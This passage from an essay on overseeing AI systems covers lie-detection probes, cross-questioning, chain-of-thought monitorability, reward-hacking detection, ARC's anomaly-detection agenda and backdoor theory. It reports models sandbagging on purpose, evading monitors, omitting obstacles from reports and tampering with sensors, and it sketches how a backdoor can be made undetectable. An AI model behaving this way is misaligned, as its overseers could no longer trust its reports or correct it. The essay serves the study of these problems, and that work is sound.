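|---|---|
| Five of the eight models | 0.904 to 0.997 |
| Conceals a belief that the user is male | 0.83 |
| Conceals a belief that the user is female | 0.81 |
| Deliberately does badly at maths | 0.63 |

This is good evidence that a lie about one's own goals can leave something to measure, but it does not show that a skilled liar would be as easy to catch. The researchers kept only those lies that a model reading the written reasoning had also flagged. A much simpler signal, how far the lying model leaned towards admitting or denying the lie when asked, had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. These models were evidently not very good at concealing their lies, and a capable schemer might be better.

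Two of the failures illustrate the labelling problem that Smith and colleagues describe. The probe did poorly on the model that underperforms at maths, but its AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the underperformance. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that without the example, the model may not have believed that it had the goal of underperforming. Another model steered paying business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaved normally with free users. When free users asked about the goal, the probe flagged only 2% of the model's denials. An overseer would want to know about this goal even if one could describe the model's behaviour with free users as a separate character that doesn't have it.

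Two groups disagree about whether more varied training data help. Hopkins's group found that combining several kinds of lie did not improve performance on new kinds. Hollinsworth's group found that detection in SHADE-Arena kept improving up to about 153,000 training examples. The groups used different models, detectors and tests, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

### Cross-questioning a liar

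A liar also has to keep an account consistent. If the vault's system claims that it spent the night checking the doors, the overseer can ask which door it checked first, how long each check took and what the temperature was in the corridor. The answers have to fit each other and the building's records. A false account of this kind is much like a faked video, and the argument about failed attempts applies to it in almost the same form.

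Suppose the system gives a consistent answer to each follow-up question with probability 0.95, independently of the others. It then stays consistent through ten questions with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and through fifty with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The overseer can also put the questions to separate copies of the model without showing any copy the others' answers. Police can compare separate accounts in this way only when they arrest several suspects.

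A flat denial is much easier to maintain than an invented account of a night's work. The system can keep saying that it has no plan for the alarm without making up any details, so its chance of answering each question consistently may be closer to 0.999. It would then get through fifty questions without contradicting itself about 95% of the time. Questioning separate copies does not help much if each copy always denies the plan.

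The experiments with follow-up questions only partly support this explanation. One of the detectors in *Did you lie?* asks 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the lie and looks for a pattern in how strongly the model favours yes or no. It worked well on prompted trivia lies but not on the models with hidden beliefs. Fine-tuning can't fully explain that failure, because the detector was still near chance when Cooney and colleagues gave models without the fine-tuning a prompt with the same instructions about the user's gender. The probe that follows the question "did you lie?" reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version and did worse on the fine-tuned one, so in that case the fine-tuning itself seems to have made the lie harder to detect.

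Asking a model whether it lied can also work. In the tests by Hopkins and colleagues, the large model Qwen3-235B identified its own lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. Models generally did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked "did you lie?". The researchers suggest that a model playing a role may stay in character when asked about itself, and that a question about somebody else lets it answer from outside the role.

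But interrogation has a weakness, as Smith and colleagues point out. Consistent answers to differently worded questions are usually good evidence of what a model believes, but not if the model is sustaining a lie. Contradictory answers are not conclusive either, because they can arise without deception, just as conflicting test results can. In the work by Hopkins and colleagues, adding a user's opinion to a question sometimes changed the model's answer at random, in either direction. When a language model with access to the full records reviewed the suspected lies, about 25% of the labels changed.

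### Reading the model's reasoning

Written reasoning is the closest thing to a second measurement of a model's intentions, and it has helped people catch both tampering and lies. OpenAI calls its usefulness for catching such behavior *monitorability*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model is more monitorable if it writes down that it is going to cheat than if it leaves this out.

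In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. One test measured whether a model could change its reasoning on request, which OpenAI considers undesirable because it makes the reasoning less trustworthy. For passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens (pieces of words), Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning.

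GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitoring in some tests, according to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. These results show what Astra can do more than what it tends to do, since OpenAI says that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding secret messages in innocent-looking text, and found it less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

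If a model's reasoning becomes less informative, an overseer loses more when trying to detect a lie about intentions than when trying to detect tampering. Overseers can still check a second camera if they suspect the first is faked, or run a hidden test if they suspect the visible one is rigged. In the alarm example, the overseer would have only the model's answer and whatever a probe finds in the model's internal state.

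A model's written reasoning can also fail to reveal that it is gaming a score. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) trained models with rewards that favoured the wrong behaviour, and monitors reading the reasoning mostly failed to identify the resulting reward hacking. The best monitorability score was 0.34, where 1 would be perfect, and a stronger monitor raised the two versions of the score by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average. Some models writing code had stopped writing anything informative before their answers.

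A model's design also affects how easy its deception is to detect. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass information repeatedly through the same layers, which lets them do more work without writing it down. When the models had reason to conceal their behaviour, extra passes made their reasoning harder to monitor on logic, science and engineering tasks but had little effect on the five other tasks.

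### Can the scores be compared?

The best tampering probe on the Python vault had an AUROC of 0.93, and Hollinsworth and colleagues report 0.995 for one pair of denials. This difference doesn't show that lies are easier to detect, because the experiments were not alike. Redwood's detectors were trained without labelled fakes, while the lie probes were trained on tens of thousands of labelled falsehoods. Redwood also used small models from 2023, and the lie probes were used on much more capable models from 2026. The scores also depend on the honest cases, since a lie is easier to distinguish from a plain true answer than from an honest plan that sounds criminal, as in Redwood's stories.

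The nearest thing to a direct comparison is Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*. They gave the same language models transcripts from several public datasets and asked them to identify reward hacking. These are the accuracies for the five models tested on all the sources, of which GPT-5 Nano was the weakest overall:

| Behaviour | Four stronger models | GPT-5 Nano | Examples, at most |
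|---|---|---|---|
| Reward tampering, such as replacing the function that checks the answer | 98–100% | 58% | 334 |
| Evaluation gaming, including altered tests and timings | 79–92% | 86% | 1,976 |
| Environment exploitation, such as patching the program that runs the tests | 54–72% | 79% | 43 |
| Deception, such as inventing steps to hide a stolen answer | 90–92% | 90% | 407 |

The top and bottom rows seem to support the claim that tampering is easier to detect, but only for the most blatant form, which is the only one with near-perfect scores. Altering tests, timings or the program that runs the tests is also sensor tampering in the sense used here, and the stronger models often did worse on those categories than on deception.

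The categories also come from different datasets, with different kinds of tasks and transcripts. On two collections of long transcripts of agents using tools, the four stronger models were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the rest. A difference between tampering and deception could therefore reflect where the examples came from. The detectors also read what the agents wrote and did. If a transcript shows an agent replacing the checking function, the detector does not need to determine whether or why several measurements agree.

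A fair test would use one model that sometimes tampers and sometimes lies about its plans, on tasks of similar difficulty. The detector would get the same number of trusted examples for both behaviors and no deception labels for either. None of these studies does this. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the original one. Lies that leave several checkable traces may be about as easy to detect as tampering, but a bare denial of a hidden aim gives an overseer less to check.

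### Deception that no measurement reveals

A model can mislead people without saying anything it believes to be false, as in the memo about the cheaper lock. Hopkins and colleagues note that a lie detector scores only assertions, and Hollinsworth's group says its probes do not look for misleading but true statements. In a mild example from practice, GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work, according to thezvi's quotation from the safety report. The model's report may contain no false sentences, though someone who repeats the work may run into the obstacles.

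Deliberate underperformance can be even harder to notice. The maths model underperforms on purpose only when questions are in English. An overseer who asked it the same problem in French would get a better answer, and the two answers would contradict each other. This test works because the problem has a known solution and the underperformance depends on the language of the question, which the overseer can change.

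Research often has neither advantage. Suppose an AI system doing safety research identifies two possible experiments and predicts that the better one would expose a weakness in its own behaviour. It proposes the other and carries it out competently. Every number it reports is correct, and nobody notices that the better experiment is missing because nobody else has thought of it. A lie detector has a false statement to examine if the system claims that its proposed experiment is the more promising one, but not if the system proposes it without comment.

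EleutherAI ran into a related difficulty in a contest for lie detectors. Most of the lies in the contest concerned facts that a judge could check without understanding anyone's goals. While using AI agents for their own research, the organisers saw how an AI could instead lie in how it weighs evidence and makes judgement calls. They doubt that a judge weaker than the system it examines would recognise these lies.

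Waiting for the results helps only if they arrive within the week or so that Roger and colleagues' oversight scheme allows. It may take years to find out that a line of research has failed, and even then the overseer may not know whether the system held back or the problem was too hard.

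## Can a strong predictor hide the difference?

A strong predictor may be able to hide the difference between a real and a fake positive. The overseer can detect a fake by its cause only if the difference shows up in the predictor's computation in a form that a practical procedure can find. In 2022 ARC objected to its own plan on the grounds that the mechanisms behind a real and a fake positive could be quite distinct, but there might be no efficient way to tell which of them produced a given forecast. ARC's best example of this problem comes from arithmetic.

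### A composite number that looks prime

The *Fermat test* checks whether a whole number n is prime. It raises a random smaller number a to the power n and divides the result by n. The number n passes if the remainder is a, which is always the case when n is prime.

The test is fast because a computer can square repeatedly and keep only the remainder each time. For n = 561 it takes 9 squarings and 3 other multiplications. For a 600-digit number it takes at most about 4,000 multiplications, but nobody knows a practical way to factor such numbers in general.

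The number 561 is 3 × 11 × 17, so it is not prime, but it passes for every a. The reason is a theorem of Fermat's: if a prime p does not divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. For 3, 11 and 17, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, and all three of these divide 560:

560 = 2 × 280 = 10 × 56 = 16 × 35.

So if one of the three primes does not divide a, then a^560 leaves remainder 1 when divided by that prime, and a^561 leaves the same remainder as a. If the prime does divide a, both a^561 and a leave remainder 0. Since a^561 and a leave the same remainder for all three primes, they also leave the same remainder when divided by 561.

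Composite numbers that pass in this way are *Carmichael numbers*. A prime n passes because its only prime factor is n, and n − 1 divides n − 1. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560. There are only 7 Carmichael numbers below 10,000, compared with 1,229 primes, so someone who checked a few dozen passing numbers would probably not find one.

A better test, known as Miller-Rabin, exposes 561 by looking at the steps on the way to a^560. With a = 2, the remainders after division by 561 are:

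| 2^35 | 2^70 | 2^140 | 2^280 | 2^560 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 263 | 166 | 67 | 1 | 1 |

Each entry is the square of the one before it modulo 561, so 67 is a square root of 1 (67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1). For a prime n, the only square roots of 1 are 1 and n − 1, because a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. But 561 divides 67² − 1 = 66 × 68 without dividing 66 or 68, so it can't be prime.

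### The same situation in the vault

ARC's comparison with sensors works like this:

| Arithmetic | Vault |
|---|---|
| a number | a plan for the robot |
| the number passes the Fermat test | the predictor forecasts that all readings will look good |
| the number is prime | the diamond stays in place |
| it is a Carmichael number | the robot fakes the readings |
| a search for a passing number with some further property | a search for a plan that looks good and is also feasible |
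| the Miller-Rabin test | a detector that can tell the two kinds of plan apart |

Carmichael numbers are rare, but a search can still find them. Suppose we search upward for a number greater than 1 that passes the Fermat test and is one more than a multiple of 560. The search returns 561, a Carmichael number, because the first prime that qualifies is 2,801. The search isn't designed to find composite numbers, but the extra condition is harder for primes to meet, just as guarding the diamond from a skilled thief may be harder than faking its presence.

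Suppose the Fermat test is the only test anyone has. The search procedure can generate Carmichael numbers as easily as primes, and nobody can tell the two apart, including the system that runs the search. A predictor of this kind would use the same opaque calculation to forecast good readings for both honest plans and plans that tamper with the sensors. ARC writes that, in some sense, it would not know whether the sensors were accurate, and it couldn't answer the question honestly even if it wanted to.

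### Would other methods fail too?

If no efficient procedure can separate the two kinds of plan, switching from mechanistic anomaly detection to another approach doesn't help much. ARC considers several alternatives.

One approach is to train a second model, a reporter, to answer questions about the diamond, and to reward honest answers. This fails if no efficient honest reporter exists, because training can't find one even if the reward strongly favours honesty and the labels are correct.

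Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, has the same limit. Researchers might understand every step of the Fermat test and still be unable to tell whether a given 600-digit number passed because it is prime. In *debate*, AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. The judge still needs a way to tell whether a forecast depends on tampering, and the best forecasts would come from a predictor that nobody can usefully question. ARC notes that debate might fail safely, by producing a less capable system instead of one that tampers. That would help little if competitors used the more capable kind.

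These arguments concern methods that have to judge a plan from its forecast in reasonable time. They don't rule out physical remedies, such as better sensors, or the possibility that people could settle a single important case with years of work, as they could factor some large numbers. But an overseer who has to judge thousands of plans a day can't spend years on each one.

### How likely are indistinguishable mechanisms?

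In 2022 ARC hoped to prove that any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms can be told apart efficiently. Christiano estimated about a 20% chance that some formal version of this claim is both true and sufficient to rule out sensor tampering, which was high enough to keep working on it.

The best evidence in favour was that ARC knew of no function with two clearly distinct ways of producing the same output and no known efficient method of telling them apart. Even primality isn't a counterexample, because the Miller-Rabin test can tell the two apart efficiently. But few people had looked for a counterexample, and the search is hard because nobody has defined "distinct mechanism" precisely.

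However, the claim covers every possible computation, and claims that broad are rarely true. Arithmetic also has examples of hidden structure that affects a result without being visible anywhere. A composite number usually fails the Fermat test, which reveals that it has factors without revealing what they are. Similarly, the determinant of a table of numbers can show that every guard can be given a door to watch without showing which guard should take which door.

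Even if a good detector exists, it may be too hard to find. Miller-Rabin is more complicated than the Fermat test, and there is no obvious automatic way to derive it from the simpler test. Mathematicians had the Fermat test long before they had a fast test that also works on Carmichael numbers. A training process that found the Fermat test might never find Miller-Rabin. ARC would like a recipe for upgrading a test, such as "randomise these parts", that takes less information to specify than the test itself.

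The best candidate is a test called AKS, which replaces the number a with a + X, where X is a symbol. If n is prime, expanding (a + X)^n and dropping multiples of n removes every middle term. With n = 3, the middle terms are 3a²X and 3aX², both multiples of 3. With n = 561, the coefficient of the X³ term leaves remainder 187 when divided by 561, so the term stays. Expanding the full expression would take far too long for a large n, but a computer can treat some small power of X as 1 and still catch a composite number with high probability. This looks a little like the Fermat test with one part made random. Christiano would be noticeably more optimistic about the whole conjecture if somebody found an automatic way to arrive at this test.

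### A game between an attacker and a defender

One way to study this question is with *backdoors*. A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently on a secret input, called the trigger, and normally on almost all others. The Alignment Research Center proposed backdoors as a test case because they put two different mechanisms in one model and make it easy to check whether a detector has found the trigger. It expected recognizing a trigger input to be much easier than deciding whether a model contains a backdoor without seeing a suspect input.

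The resulting theory appeared in 2025, when Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, analysed the following game:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an original function f from some class F and a way of drawing random inputs. The functions answer 0 or 1.
2. Chance draws the trigger from those inputs.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
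4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender can read the function's full description and run it on further random inputs, and must say which case it is.

The trigger has to be random. If the attacker could choose it, or see it before choosing f, the defender could face two functions, either of which might equally well be the original.

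The defender's performance depends on how flexible the class F is. The *VC dimension* of F is the largest number of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, rules of the form "sound the alarm if the temperature is above t" have VC dimension 1. At any single temperature, the alarm can sound or stay silent, depending on t. But given two temperatures, such as 10 °C and 20 °C, no rule sounds the alarm only at the lower one.

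Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing time can win almost always if and only if ε = o(1/VC(F)), which means that ε must shrink faster than 1/VC(F) as the problem grows. Their proof also gives bounds for particular cases. For a class with a VC dimension of 1,000, the best defender's chance of winning lies within these limits:

| Share of inputs the attacker may change (ε) | At least | At most |
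|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50.05% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |

The winning defence learns a fresh copy of the function from a sample of its answers and checks whether the copy agrees with the function on the suspect input. With ε at one in a million, each sample would have about 200,000 answers, few enough that at least 80% of samples contain no altered answer. The copy then usually gives the original answer on the trigger, while the backdoored function gives the altered one. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote.

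The general version of this defence takes exponential time. It becomes fast if functions in the class can be learned quickly from examples. For richer classes, there may be no fast defence.

### When no fast defence exists

Christiano and colleagues prove the negative theorem for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations that can represent any computation of fixed size. No fast defender can do noticeably better than a coin toss on circuits of reasonable size. The proof relies on two standard assumptions in cryptography. The first is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible, which means scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs of equal size that behave identically.

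The attacker starts with a program that uses a secret key to give random-looking answers, and scrambles the program. To insert the backdoor, the attacker replaces the key with a damaged one that works on every input except the trigger and gives no clue to the missing answer. The attacker then writes the wrong answer for the trigger directly into the program and scrambles the result.

Comparing the original and backdoored programs with a hypothetical third program shows why the defender can't notice the backdoor. The third program uses the damaged key but contains the right answer for the trigger. It behaves exactly like the original, so scrambling makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from the backdoored program only in that written-in answer, and nobody can tell whether the answer is right without the full key. The defender therefore can't distinguish the original from the backdoored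 program.

The two mechanisms here are very different, since one computes the answer from a key and the other looks it up. A detector also exists for any particular backdoored program, because it only has to recognise one input, but nobody can find that detector efficiently by reading the program.

### When looking at the mechanism works

Decision trees are a much more favourable case. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input, with each result determining the next test, until it reaches an endpoint that gives the answer. The defence counts the tests and flags the input if there were too many.

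Suppose the trees have 1,000 endpoints, the input bits are independent coin tosses, and the defender wants 99% confidence. The attacker may change fewer than one answer in 10 billion. The defender flags any input whose path asks 17 or more different questions. False alarms are rare because each such path covers less than one input in 100,000, so even 1,000 of them would cover under 1% of inputs.

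The original tree reaches the trigger in 16 questions or fewer at least 99% of the time. When it does, the backdoored tree must use at least 18 questions to reach the trigger. If its path were shorter, too many other inputs would follow the same two paths as the trigger, and the number of changed answers would exceed the limit.

This defence takes no longer than evaluating the tree once and needs no further examples. Christiano and colleagues call it "mechanistic" because it uses how the answer was produced. It is a small, proven example of what ARC hopes to do with predictors.

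The paper also gives an example where simple checks of this kind fail. A formula has 21 yes-or-no inputs and a backdoor that responds only when the first 20 are "yes" and the last is "no". The obvious way to write the formula includes a part that checks whether the first 20 are all "yes". This happens about once in a million random inputs, so that part's output is unusual when the trigger arrives. Thomas Read found another way to write the same formula in which each logical operation receives every combination of inputs at least one time in eight. A detector that checked the operations one by one would find nothing unusual. Rewriting the formula first would expose the backdoor, but nobody knows what the corresponding rewriting would be for a large neural network.

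### What follows for tampering that nobody planted?

The theorems concern a deliberate attacker. Christiano and colleagues present backdoors as an analogy for a model that behaves well in training and badly later, but they think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the construction from their negative theorem. A predictor of camera footage could still be hard to interpret in practice, since researchers already struggle to work out what trained networks are doing. But the theorem gives no reason to expect the worst case from a predictor that nobody has deliberately obfuscated.

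The positive results don't carry over easily either. They require a random trigger and a limit on how many inputs the backdoor affects. In the SmartVault, a search procedure picks the plan with the best forecast, so it selects for inputs that produce undeservedly good forecasts, however rare they are. Nothing keeps tampering below a share ε. Christiano and colleagues also distrust defences that learn a fresh copy, because similar training produced the unwanted behaviour and might do so again. They are more hopeful about mechanistic defences but have few examples of them.

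Access to the whole training process gives an overseer an advantage over the defender in the game. A defender who had the original key to the scrambled program could expose the backdoor at once by computing the right answer and comparing it with the program's output.

### How ARC's view has changed

By 2026 ARC planned to use this advantage. In an overview of ARC's research, Michael Winer writes that if somebody could deliberately scramble a network's weights, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore intends to watch training and record each new piece of structure as the model acquires it. Winer thinks extracting everything a model has learned would be completely infeasible from the finished network, but is likely to be possible from the training process.

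That is a considerable change from 2022, when ARC hoped that the difference between mechanisms would be enough on its own. Recording training helps more with the scrambled program than with the primality example, because it recovers only distinctions that the model once had in readable form. If a model learned the Fermat test but never learned Miller-Rabin, a record of its training would not contain Miller-Rabin.

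Winer admits that ARC has no non-trivial example of identifying structure that it fully understands, and says that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". Christiano is more confident, claiming in a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* to have "much clearer answers" to most of the questions it raises than ARC had in 2025, although not necessarily more comforting ones.

David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, is doubtful about even an easier problem, in which everyone agrees on what counts as an anomaly. Suppose developers have a slow model they trust and a fast one they don't, and the fast one has learned to give the same answers as the slow one. The detector must flag cases where the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would give, without running the slow model. ARC hoped to find parts of the two models that do corresponding work. Matolcsi's extreme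 counterexample is chess, where the slow model tries every continuation to the end of the game and the fast one is a strong neural network. They often choose the same move, but Matolcsi can't imagine matching the network's internal activity to steps in the exhaustive search.

The chess example is deliberately extreme, but Matolcsi expects similar trouble with realistic models. If the slow model reasons at length and looks things up online, the two agree partly because of what is on the internet. Matolcsi's view is an informed judgement, not a proof, but it suggests that defining the anomaly exactly, which philosophers might regard as the hard part, would still leave most of the work undone.

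### Predictors that take shortcuts

Another, more ordinary possibility is that the predictor never computes whether the diamond is there, because it can forecast the readings without doing so. Suppose that, as a result of training, 997 of every 1,000 of the robot's plans end with all three sensors showing a diamond. A predictor that always forecasts three good readings is then right 99.7% of the time. Its computation represents neither the diamond nor the rocks, so no detector could extract either.

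Roger and colleagues illustrate what they need from a predictor with an imaginary helper called Rob. Rob understands how the predictor works on the trusted set and nothing else. He follows the computation behind the forecast for the first sensor, then guesses the forecasts for the others:

- In a real positive, Rob recognises the step where the predictor establishes that the diamond is present, so he expects the other sensors to show it too.
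- In a fake positive, the first sensor's good reading comes about in a way that Rob has never seen, and he has no idea what the others will show.

Rob can tell the cases apart only if the predictor first computes something about the diamond and then uses it to forecast each reading. Roger and colleagues tried to build datasets where this shared step seemed necessary, but they say no simple test can confirm that a predictor uses it. The step might also differ between the trusted and untrusted sets, in which case honest plans would puzzle Rob too.

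A probe trained with true labels gives some indication of whether the network already represents the difference, as it did for Redwood's stories. Retraining the whole network on true labels is less useful because the network may learn to recognise the diamond during retraining. In practice, an overseer has true labels only for trusted cases, where a shortcut is most likely to look like the real thing.

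Shortcuts are a milder problem than the primality example because a better predictor would fix them. Besides varying the training examples, developers can have the predictor forecast more than the three readings. The Alignment Research Center expected to need these extra targets for its toy vault, including, for example, the full state of the grid in a code that people can't read. Such targets make shortcuts harder because it is difficult to forecast every rock's position without keeping track of the rocks.

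### Predictors that are too sure

The argument about failed attempts holds only if the predictor thinks an attempt could fail. But a very capable predictor that examines a very competent plan may be certain the plan will work.

Suppose the robot now fails at each of three sensors only once in a million attempts. Mixed readings then occur about 3 times in a million. A set of 20,000 tampering plans, the size of the untrusted set in the Python vault, would contain an average of 0.06 plans with mixed readings. The training data would almost never include a failure, and treating failure as impossible would barely hurt the predictor's performance. A probe that looks for traces of possible failure could then find none, even though tampering this reliable is the most dangerous kind.

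However, a predictor that is certain about one plan can still make forecasts about others. If it models the room, it should still be able to forecast what camera 1 would show with the rock two cells to the left. The overseer may have to change the plan to get that forecast, because the forecast for the original plan no longer includes that possibility. The second difference between real and fake positives also remains, because a predictor can forecast a fake with complete certainty and still compute that forecast from its model of the rocks.

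Training a system to satisfy a detector can undo either difference, because it rewards any tampering that the detector misses.

### Does tampering take deliberate effort?

ARC offers two further replies in case a predictor can't distinguish the mechanisms. The first is to examine the system that proposes plans. It may be impossible to build sensors that a powerful AI can't fool, but it is much easier to build ones that nobody fools by accident. If three objects land at random on a grid of 400 cells, the chance that each lands in the particular cell it needs to occupy is 1 in 64 million. If a robot regularly achieves this, something must be guiding its moves, and that guidance might be visible inside the system that proposes them.

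An example from arithmetic partly supports this reply. One way to build a Carmichael number is to choose k so that 6k + 1, 12k + 1 and 18k + 1 are all prime, and multiply them. With k = 1 this gives 7 × 13 × 19 = 1,729. The working includes the factors, so an inspector who sees it knows that the number is composite, even without a better primality test.

But the search that returned 561 found a Carmichael number without any such working, by trying candidates in order and keeping the first that passed. So the reply depends on whether fakes are too rare for a search to find by chance, even after allowing for everything else that makes the search more likely to find them. A proposer that has learned to generate competent plans will find successful tampering more often than one that generates plans at random. ARC hopes that sensors could be hard enough to fool that this general competence would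 not be enough to tamper with them successfully.

ARC sees a bigger obstacle in the next step, proposing plans. If a predictor can predict success without distinguishing honest plans from tampering, a proposer might be able to suggest successful plans without distinguishing them either. ARC doesn't know whether this can happen. The primality example doesn't easily extend to proposing plans, which may be a sign that proposing is fundamentally different from predicting.

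Another objection is that, however well the sensors are protected, a system can always propose the short plan of building another agent and telling it to tamper with them. The first system would not need to understand the sensors. ARC answers that the second agent would then have to tamper deliberately, so the signs of effort should be found there. This seems right in principle, but the overseer would have to inspect a machine that the first system designed, perhaps before it exists.

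### Does a competent tamperer know what it is doing?

The second reply is that a system able to fool every sensor surely understands that it is doing so. Roger and colleagues assume this when they write that an AI that has successfully tampered has important information that its overseer lacks. If so, the problem is to extract that information, and we can set aside the case where the AI doesn't have it.

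The intuition is strong for physical tampering. Blocking a camera with a rock requires taking account of where the camera points and what colour the rock is. Whether a number is prime is more like a bare fact, with little structure for a model to represent. ARC suggests that a predictor with a detailed mechanical understanding of the room might be unable to behave like the Fermat test, and that developers could check whether their predictors have this understanding.

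It is harder to say what would count as knowing. Suppose the overseer moves camera 1 and the robot moves the rock in response. The robot's response could come from knowledge, but it could also come from a procedure that searches through plans and keeps the one with the best forecast. In that case, all the understanding would be in the predictor, and whether anyone can read it there would still be an open question.

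ARC is also wary of using a definition to exclude cases where a system can't distinguish tampering from success. The argument would be that such a system doesn't "know" it is tampering, so its behaviour is not a failure of alignment. But people would still lose control to a machine that carried out clever plans against them. ARC thinks that as long as nobody can define knowledge clearly, excluding such cases makes it too easy to overlook failures that nobody understands.

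A more practical version avoids the definition. Developers could regularly measure how hard it is to train a system to answer questions about the room correctly, and treat a sudden rise in difficulty as a warning that its forecasts no longer depend on anything it can report. They can score the answers only when they know what is in the room, so the warning would have to appear in those cases before the system is used in cases they can't check. ARC thinks that even if indistinguishable mechanisms exist, developers may be able to work around them for a long time, possibly even in fairly superhuman systems.
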